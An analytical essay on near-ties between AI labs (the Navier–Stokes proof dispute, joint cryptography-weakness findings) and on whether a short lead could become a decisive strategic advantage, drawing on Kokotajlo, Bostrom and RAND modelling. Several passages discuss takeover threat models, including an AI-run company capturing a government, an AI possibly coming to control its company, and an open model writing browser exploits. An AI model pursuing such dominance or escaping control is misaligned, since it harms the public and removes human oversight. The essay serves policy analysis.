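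OpenAI executives put the cost of the search in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), or about $6.5 million at that price.

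| | No outside force | Smooth outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler (ν = 0) | OpenAI, September; Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu, November | Buckmaster and Alpöge, August |
| Navier–Stokes | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November | OpenAI, September |

By early September, the two sides had not proved any of the same theorems. The dispute is about how OpenAI came to use a force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* quotes Buckmaster as saying that almost nobody else he knew of was working on this approach, so hearing that OpenAI's proof was "forced" was "a bright red flag". He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex. But Buckmaster wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

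In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as denying this, saying, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." The same article reports that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes was similar to the pair's, though OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly. The company also conceded that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. According to KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026), OpenAI has said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period includes the August breakthrough but not all of the pair's earlier work.

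OpenAI could have reached the same approach without a leak. The official prize problem has four versions, two of which allow an outside force. OpenAI gave versions with and without a force to separate groups of agents. The agents could search a saved copy of the internet, which presumably included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

A Belgian researcher who knows Buckmaster slightly sets out three possibilities in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). OpenAI may have used the drafts, learned indirectly that the approach was promising, or found a similar method independently. The researcher thinks the public evidence isn't enough to tell which happened.

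OpenAI says it began the search because of a rumour that someone had succeeded, so its work was not strictly independent, whatever happened to the drafts. The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't solved a prize problem, but OpenAI still concluded from it that the search was worth starting.

It is less clear whether OpenAI also knew which problem the rumour was about. OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, but hasn't said exactly when. Buckmaster, who is well known for work on fluid equations, wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on September 3, two days before the agents finished. If the people directing the agents had made the connection by then, they had a reason besides their success with Euler to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Dated internal messages could show whether they had made it.

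Buckmaster and Alpöge published early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI, so the 12-hour gap between the two announcements is almost no evidence of a tie. On November 20 they released a stronger result than OpenAI's, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, which Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. By then they had known for ten weeks that a forced blow-up was possible, so this proof wasn't independent of OpenAI's success either.

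### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

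The findings seem to be real. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as calling the discovery new and valid. Both companies also moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities had been aiming for the start of 2031.

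It is much harder to say whether this was a multiple, because the statement doesn't say that the companies found the same weakness. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has named the affected standards or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the mathematics behind them. Two attacks on the same algorithm would be a close match, but attacks on unrelated algorithms would show only that both companies looked for weaknesses and found some.

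"Separately" is also the companies' own word, and it could mean only that their researchers didn't work together. One company might have begun its search after hearing that the other had found something. There is no evidence that this happened, but without dates, nobody outside the companies can rule it out.

Both companies did know that such a search could succeed. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The paper gave OpenAI a reason to run similar tests, if it wasn't doing so already, but as far as outsiders know, it gave no clue to the weaknesses described in the December statement.

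According to Anthropic, these weaknesses had always existed in the mathematics. Human cryptographers had missed them, so the models had probably become more capable. If two companies train similarly capable models and put them through similar tests, both may find a weakness within months, even if nobody suspected it was there. Price's blindfolded apple-pickers would likewise reach higher apples at about the same time if they were all given ladders on the same day.

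### What the labs had in common

Shared ability of this kind helps explain many near-ties between AI labs. The leading labs buy similar chips in similar quantities, so their models tend to reach a given level at about the same time. This doesn't make their discoveries less independent, but it means the labs can finish together without having foreseen anything. It also fits the hazard model, in which near-ties after a long wait suggest that something has recently raised everyone's chances.

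Published methods are a second common cause, and they also allow for independent discovery. DeepSeek and Moonshot could read the same papers on reinforcement learning, and Buckmaster, Alpöge and OpenAI's agents could all start from the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but each still had to find the rest. If anything, this supports the foresight argument, because much of the solution was already public.

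Staff movement is a stronger reason to doubt that the results were independent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers still move between AI companies. Someone who changes jobs may bring a solution, or just the knowledge that a certain experiment failed, which can save the new employer months of work. No public evidence shows that this decided any of the three cases, but outsiders would rarely know if it had.

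In the two cases where the order of events is known, the later results were less independent mainly because the followers had heard news of success. The followers of o1 knew that a large investment in reinforcement learning would probably produce results, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on mathematics after hearing a rumour. A rival that needs to hear that a search is worthwhile before starting it can still catch up quickly. This does not settle how much a lead of days or months would matter.

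### Who could have seen it coming

Of the three cases, Navier–Stokes has the clearest example of a missing piece that someone could have named beforehand. The prize rules required a smooth force, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a rough one, so anyone who took their approach seriously knew what it lacked. But computer simulations had been the dominant approach since 2013, so a forecaster who surveyed the whole field would probably have heard far more about them.

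This partly supports Yudkowsky, because a crowded field had largely ignored the piece that mattered. It also partly supports Christiano, because weaker results came first: a blow-up of the Euler equations inside a cylinder, then one with a rough force, then one with a smooth force. Someone following Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work would have seen a solution getting closer, while someone following only the prize would have seen a problem stay open for 26 years and then be solved in less than a week.

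People working on reasoning models could name the goal and had most of the ingredients, but many focused on the wrong ones until a competitor's success encouraged them to keep trying. In cryptography, the July paper made it reasonable to expect that AI would find more weaknesses. Whether anyone expected these particular weaknesses depends on what they are.

The companies have a good reason to keep the methods secret, since publishing them could help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the dates. Both companies reported to the US government, so officials should have two dated reports, much as the Patent Office had dated papers from Bell and Gray. If the government eventually releases the reports, they will show whether the findings match and roughly how far apart in time they were.

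In future, a lab could also establish the date of a finding without revealing it, by publishing a *hash* of the write-up the same day. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later sees the write-up can check that it matches the hash, which would prove that the lab had the result by that date.

Neither record would show what each lab had heard about the other before it started looking. The telephone's inventors produced that evidence, in letters, drafts and sworn testimony, because they were suing each other. Anthropic and OpenAI issued their statement together, and so far neither has any reason to challenge the other's account.

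## Whether a short lead in AI could be decisive

Two labs can solve the same problem within weeks of each other and still be far apart overall. The best public measure of the overall gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results on more than 50 tests into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4, released on March 14, 2023, led the index for 352 days. By June 2026, another 17 models had led it, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these later leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

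Companies stay ahead longer than single models do, because a company often beats its own record. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, and together they kept the company ahead for 194 days in a row. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, the record passed from one lab to another 12 times between GPT-4's release and November 2026. Excluding GPT-4's long run, a lab's lead lasted about three months on average. Epoch counts any higher score as a new record, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so the real leads may have been somewhat longer.

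In October 2026, five leading models from three companies scored between 166 and 169 (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is worth about four months. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score was rising by only about eight points a year before April 2024. At that rate, five points would have been worth more than seven months.

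Who is ahead also depends on the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, it set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A lab that wants AI to speed up its own research may care more about the software score.

The gap is wider for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 they were an average of four months behind the best closed models. Its test was lenient: an open model counted as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, published in October 2025, was three months.

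Mantell and Stewart put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its own tests and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these lags also roughly measure how far American companies are ahead of China.

### What the index misses

The index includes only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but didn't release it until April 16, 2025. In between, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced o1 at the top of the index, with a lower score than o3 later got. So the index shows Google overtaking OpenAI when OpenAI had already announced what was probably a better model, though OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it. No model since GPT-4 has stayed at the top for as long as the 117 days between o3's announcement and its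 release.

Unreleased models also produced some of the near-ties of 2026, so the labs' private positions may still differ from their public ones. The real leader could be a different company, or further ahead than the index shows. Epoch AI acknowledges that, for this reason, its figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. Another reason is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests.

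A model's score also doesn't show how many copies its owner can run, or how much money the owner earns to build the next model. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If both countries had equally good models and used all of this hardware to run them, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one.

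### Close rivals against a fast takeoff

Many people conclude from gaps like these that nobody will dominate. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) paraphrases their argument: sudden jumps in technology are rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. In their view, AI will therefore develop more like the Industrial Revolution, with many groups trading and stealing ideas. If one group pulls ahead, others only slightly less powerful can join forces against it.

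This is the no-lead argument applied to power instead of markets, and the index fits it fairly well. But the argument assumes that a rival a few weeks behind can still stop the leader, and whether it can depends on how much changes in those weeks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this the central question in *Superintelligence* (2014), which popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff, the period in which a self-improving AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, with the gap between the leading projects. If the takeoff lasts three weeks and the nearest rival is seven weeks behind, the leader finishes four weeks before the rival starts. If it lasts three years, the two go through almost all of it together.

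Even in the fast case, the leader would have to use its four weeks to do something that the rival couldn't undo. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and didn't take over the world. It may have lacked a decisive strategic advantage, since it had few bombs at first, or it may have had one and chosen not to use it. Historians would find it hard to tell which.

### From thirty years to four months

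Kokotajlo asked in 2019 whether a short lead could be decisive even without a sudden takeoff. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and argued roughly as follows:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as 30 years was then.
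3. Technology projects often have leads of that length, and a well-funded AI lab could keep one for a few years.
4. Therefore a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, with a probability of at least 30 percent.

To support the first premise, Kokotajlo points out that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also imagines all of Germany in 1939 travelling back to fight the world of 1910, and gives it about a 90 percent chance of winning. His estimate is plausible for battles, but an army also has to occupy what it conquers, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that he is not a historian. No country has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others, so the premise is a thought experiment.

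The second premise lets us convert measured leads in AI into industrial-era ones. If each lead below somehow lasted until progress was 10 or 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, it would be worth this much:

| Lead | Length | Worth at 10 times the speed | Worth at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median stay at the top since GPT-4 | 7 weeks | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| Closed models over open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months | 3.3 years | 33 years |
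| OpenAI with o1-mini and o1 | 194 days | 5.3 years | 53 years |
| GPT-4 | 352 days | 9.6 years | 96 years |

None of these leads is worth 30 years at 10 times the speed, but at 100 times, every lead except the median stay is. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which end of Christiano's range is right.

Kokotajlo's own scenario has the same problem. The leading lab starts a year ahead, but leaks and spying cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo says those six months would be worth 15 to 150 industrial-era years. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, they would be worth 5 to 50 years, which often isn't enough. He may have assumed that progress had sped up further by then.

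### Hoarded ideas and public ideas

A lab can be ahead of every rival without innovating faster than all of them together. Kokotajlo shows this with a simple model in which each project finds ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. A project can use its own ideas and any that are public, but not those other projects are hoarding.

Suppose there are 900 public ideas, the leader has 60 secret ideas, and each of nine rivals has 40 of its own. The rivals together hold 360 secret ideas, six times as many as the leader, but each rival can use only 940 ideas while the leader can use 960. If having more ideas speeds up discovery, the leader also finds new ones slightly faster, so its lead over each rival grows.

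The lead disappears if the rivals pool what they know, since together they would have 1,260 ideas. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to build, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because once AI does much of the research, as Anthropic says it has begun to, labs could share a lot of research ability just by sharing a model. Kokotajlo also argued that a successful coalition would just be another project that might dominate, and that still holds.

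The model also assumes that the leader can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people, companies and governments would work much as they do now. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, for example, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also expected investors to fund a lab for about five years without requiring it to sell its discoveries, as Google's parent company was then doing with DeepMind.

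### Kokotajlo's correction

A few months later Kokotajlo realised that the argument had a serious flaw, which none of its critics seemed to have noticed. He had confused the lead in ideas with the lead in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). In the model, the leader's advantage in ideas can grow, but the argument requires a lead of a certain number of months or years.

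His example is two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The gap between them is 30 metres at 10 metres per second and 90 metres at 30 metres per second, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Labs that share nothing are like these cars. The rival speeds up too, so the leader's lead grows in ideas but not in time.

Most labs get many of their ideas from outside. Kokotajlo compares the leading lab and its rival to two accelerating cars. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public, he says, it is as if a strong wind provided 90 percent of the first car's acceleration and pushed the second car just as hard. The first car's lead then grows only slightly in distance and shrinks a lot in time.

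Suppose a lab is 100 ideas ahead in a field that produces 100 ideas a year. Its lead is one year. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and the lab is still 100 ideas ahead, its lead shrinks to a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

We can extend the example to labs that do some of their research in secret. Suppose a share s of each lab's new ideas comes from its own secret work, the rest is public, and the labs are otherwise equally good. The leader's extra ideas then speed up only its secret work. If the whole field becomes F times as fast, the lead in ideas is multiplied by about F^s and the lead in time by about F^(s − 1). The table shows how the same one-year lead changes when the field becomes ten times as fast.

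| Share of new ideas from a lab's own secret work | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 126 | between 6 and 7 weeks |
| 30% | 200 | 10 weeks |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 year |

A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the size of the lead in ideas rather than in years. Kokotajlo answered "maybe", but the original argument already implies it. If a 30-year lead was enough when the field produced 100 ideas a year, and a three-year lead is enough at 1,000 a year, then a lead of 3,000 ideas is enough at either speed.

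None of the leads in the table comes close to 3,000 ideas. If the field became 100 times as fast, a lab that started a year ahead would build a lead of 3,000 ideas only if about three-quarters of its new ideas came from its own secret work. Kokotajlo concludes that if the leader contributes only a small part of the progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

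### Which leads could still be decisive

The calculation assumes that rival labs are equally productive. Kokotajlo still thought that a company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Suppose the field produces 1,000 ideas a year. The leader finds 300 and keeps them secret, its nearest rival does the same with 100, and the other 600 are public. The leader gains 900 ideas a year and the rival 700, so a lead of 100 ideas grows to 300 after one year. The rival would originally have needed about seven weeks to gain the ideas it lacked, and now needs about five months.

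At that pace the leader would need more than 14 years to get 3,000 ideas ahead. If the field produced 10,000 ideas a year and the shares stayed the same, it would need less than a year and a half. So Kokotajlo's claim about a 30 percent share is reasonable if the pace is at the fast end of the range and no rival has a similar share. In the October scores, three companies were within three points of one another, so such a large difference between the top labs seems unlikely, at least for the models they had released.

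A country is more likely than a company to have a large share of the research. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. The American share of computing power makes this a real possibility. Kokotajlo thinks a company could still gain a decisive lead, because small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company using its AI to make lobbying and activism unusually effective and taking over a government that way, and by then the AI might be controlling the company.

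A lead could also be decisive in one field without being large overall. Another commenter expected progress on each capability to come in bursts, fast when people first pursue it successfully and slower once they have found the easy ideas. Different projects would then lead in different capabilities, and one might gain an overwhelming advantage in a single important one, such as breaking into computers.

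Recent tests suggest that a short lead would be hard to exploit safely. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. A country with such a model could do serious damage to one that was ahead, so the leader would need much better defences as well as better attacks.

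Kokotajlo has not returned to the original argument, but he told a commenter that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change, because secrets won't leak ten times as fast just because research moves ten times as fast. He had also become more interested in points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome. Such a point could come before any group was strong enough to dominate the rest, so a lack of clear leaders wouldn't be very reassuring.

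### How economic feedback could make a lead permanent

Kokotajlo's model leaves out money, although a lab that sells its AI can use the profits to buy more chips. Sytsma (2026) models this effect in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which feedback keeps widening the gap between a leader and a follower until the follower can hardly compete.

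The model tracks the gaps between two rival economies in AI quality, AI use, hardware and, in some versions, capital. Better AI leads to wider use, which provides experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. These effects are counteracted by the spread of technology to the follower and the time the leader needs to build factories and data centres.

A much simpler example shows why the outcome can go either way. Let T be the leader's advantage in technology and D its advantage in deployment, meaning how widely it uses AI. Suppose that copying removes 30 percent of T each year, investment by the follower removes 20 percent of D, and each advantage adds to the other at a rate c:

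yearly change in T = cD − 0.3T

yearly change in D = cT − 0.2D

Both advantages fade if c² is less than 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, and both keep growing if it is more. If c is 0.2, the lead disappears. If c is 0.3, it eventually grows by about 5 percent a year. The size of the original lead affects how large the gap is at any given time, but not whether it eventually grows or disappears. At that rate of growth, a lead of a few weeks could become permanent, but it would take about 13 years to double, which gives the follower a long time to respond.

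Sytsma ran the full model thousands of times with widely varying assumptions and found the same two patterns. In some runs the early lead faded, and in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was enough to produce dominance but wasn't necessary, since experience and reinvested profits could also produce it. The studies of pioneering firms include examples of both patterns. EMI lost its lead in scanners, and Samsung reinvested to keep its lead in memory chips.

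A follower's options depend on the cause of the leader's dominance. Sytsma found that followers could delay or prevent dominance that came from experience and investment, and that their efforts were much more effective while the gap was small. But once an intelligence explosion was under way, most interventions had little effect.

These results don't show how likely dominance is, because nobody knows how realistic the assumptions in each run are. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, that people can deploy it reliably, and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. Slow adoption would probably weaken the feedback, and an accident at the leading lab could end its lead.

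### AI that speeds up AI research

An intelligence explosion would require AI to speed up AI research a lot, and some evidence suggests that it has started to. The most direct evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in a year. Epoch AI also found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged code that represented a very high level of effort on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8 percent a year later.

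That is a fourfold increase, but only in how often people finished large pieces of code on one project. Research also requires choosing experiments, waiting for computers to run them and working out what the results mean, so overall progress has probably sped up by much less. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted, as one would expect if AI was speeding up research, but Bogaart and colleagues point out that this is a single data point.

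Faster research helps the leader stay ahead only if its rivals don't get the same help. Anyone can pay to use Codex or Claude, including people at other AI companies, so a model on public sale tends to help the leader's rivals too. A lab gets a private advantage from models it hasn't released, or from running far more copies than its rivals can afford. The index can't measure either advantage. If labs begin to keep their best models for internal use, public scores could stay close while one lab's lead grew.

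### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring a frontier lab that has built a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

This is longer than the seven weeks a model typically stays at the top, and 90 days is about as long as a lab stays there on average. But a lab that waited alone would lose less ground than this comparison suggests, because it could keep working with its older models and would lose only the extra speed of the new one. If the new model makes research m times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days puts the lab behind by W × (1 − 1/m) days.

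| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Days lost in a 60-day wait | Days lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5 | 8 |
| 1.5 times | 20 | 30 |
| 2 times | 30 | 45 |
| 10 times | 54 | 81 |

If new models speed up research only a little, a lab could probably wait alone without falling far behind. If each new model doubles the speed of research, a lab that builds two a year would lose up to three months a year, enough to use up a typical lead. So waiting alone would set a lab back more just as AI becomes good enough at research for the wait to matter. The lab might also have to delay releasing the new model until the wait is over, because otherwise rivals could use it for their own research while the lab could not.

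A law that applied to every American lab would remove most of this disadvantage between them, but not their disadvantage against Chinese labs. Suppose Chinese labs didn't wait, and each new American model doubled the speed of research. Three 90-day waits would set American labs back about 135 days, which is more than the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models but less than the six months it found on the stricter test. American labs could therefore probably wait once or twice without losing their lead, particularly if their unreleased models are further ahead than their public ones. To wait more times than that, they would need China to wait too, or would have to accept a closer race.

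The loss from waiting depends mostly on m, which only the labs can measure at present. A lab could give some of its research teams the new model and others the old one for a few weeks, then compare how much they get done. If labs had to report the results to a regulator, the regulator could base each model's wait on how much that model speeds up research, instead of using the same number of days for all.
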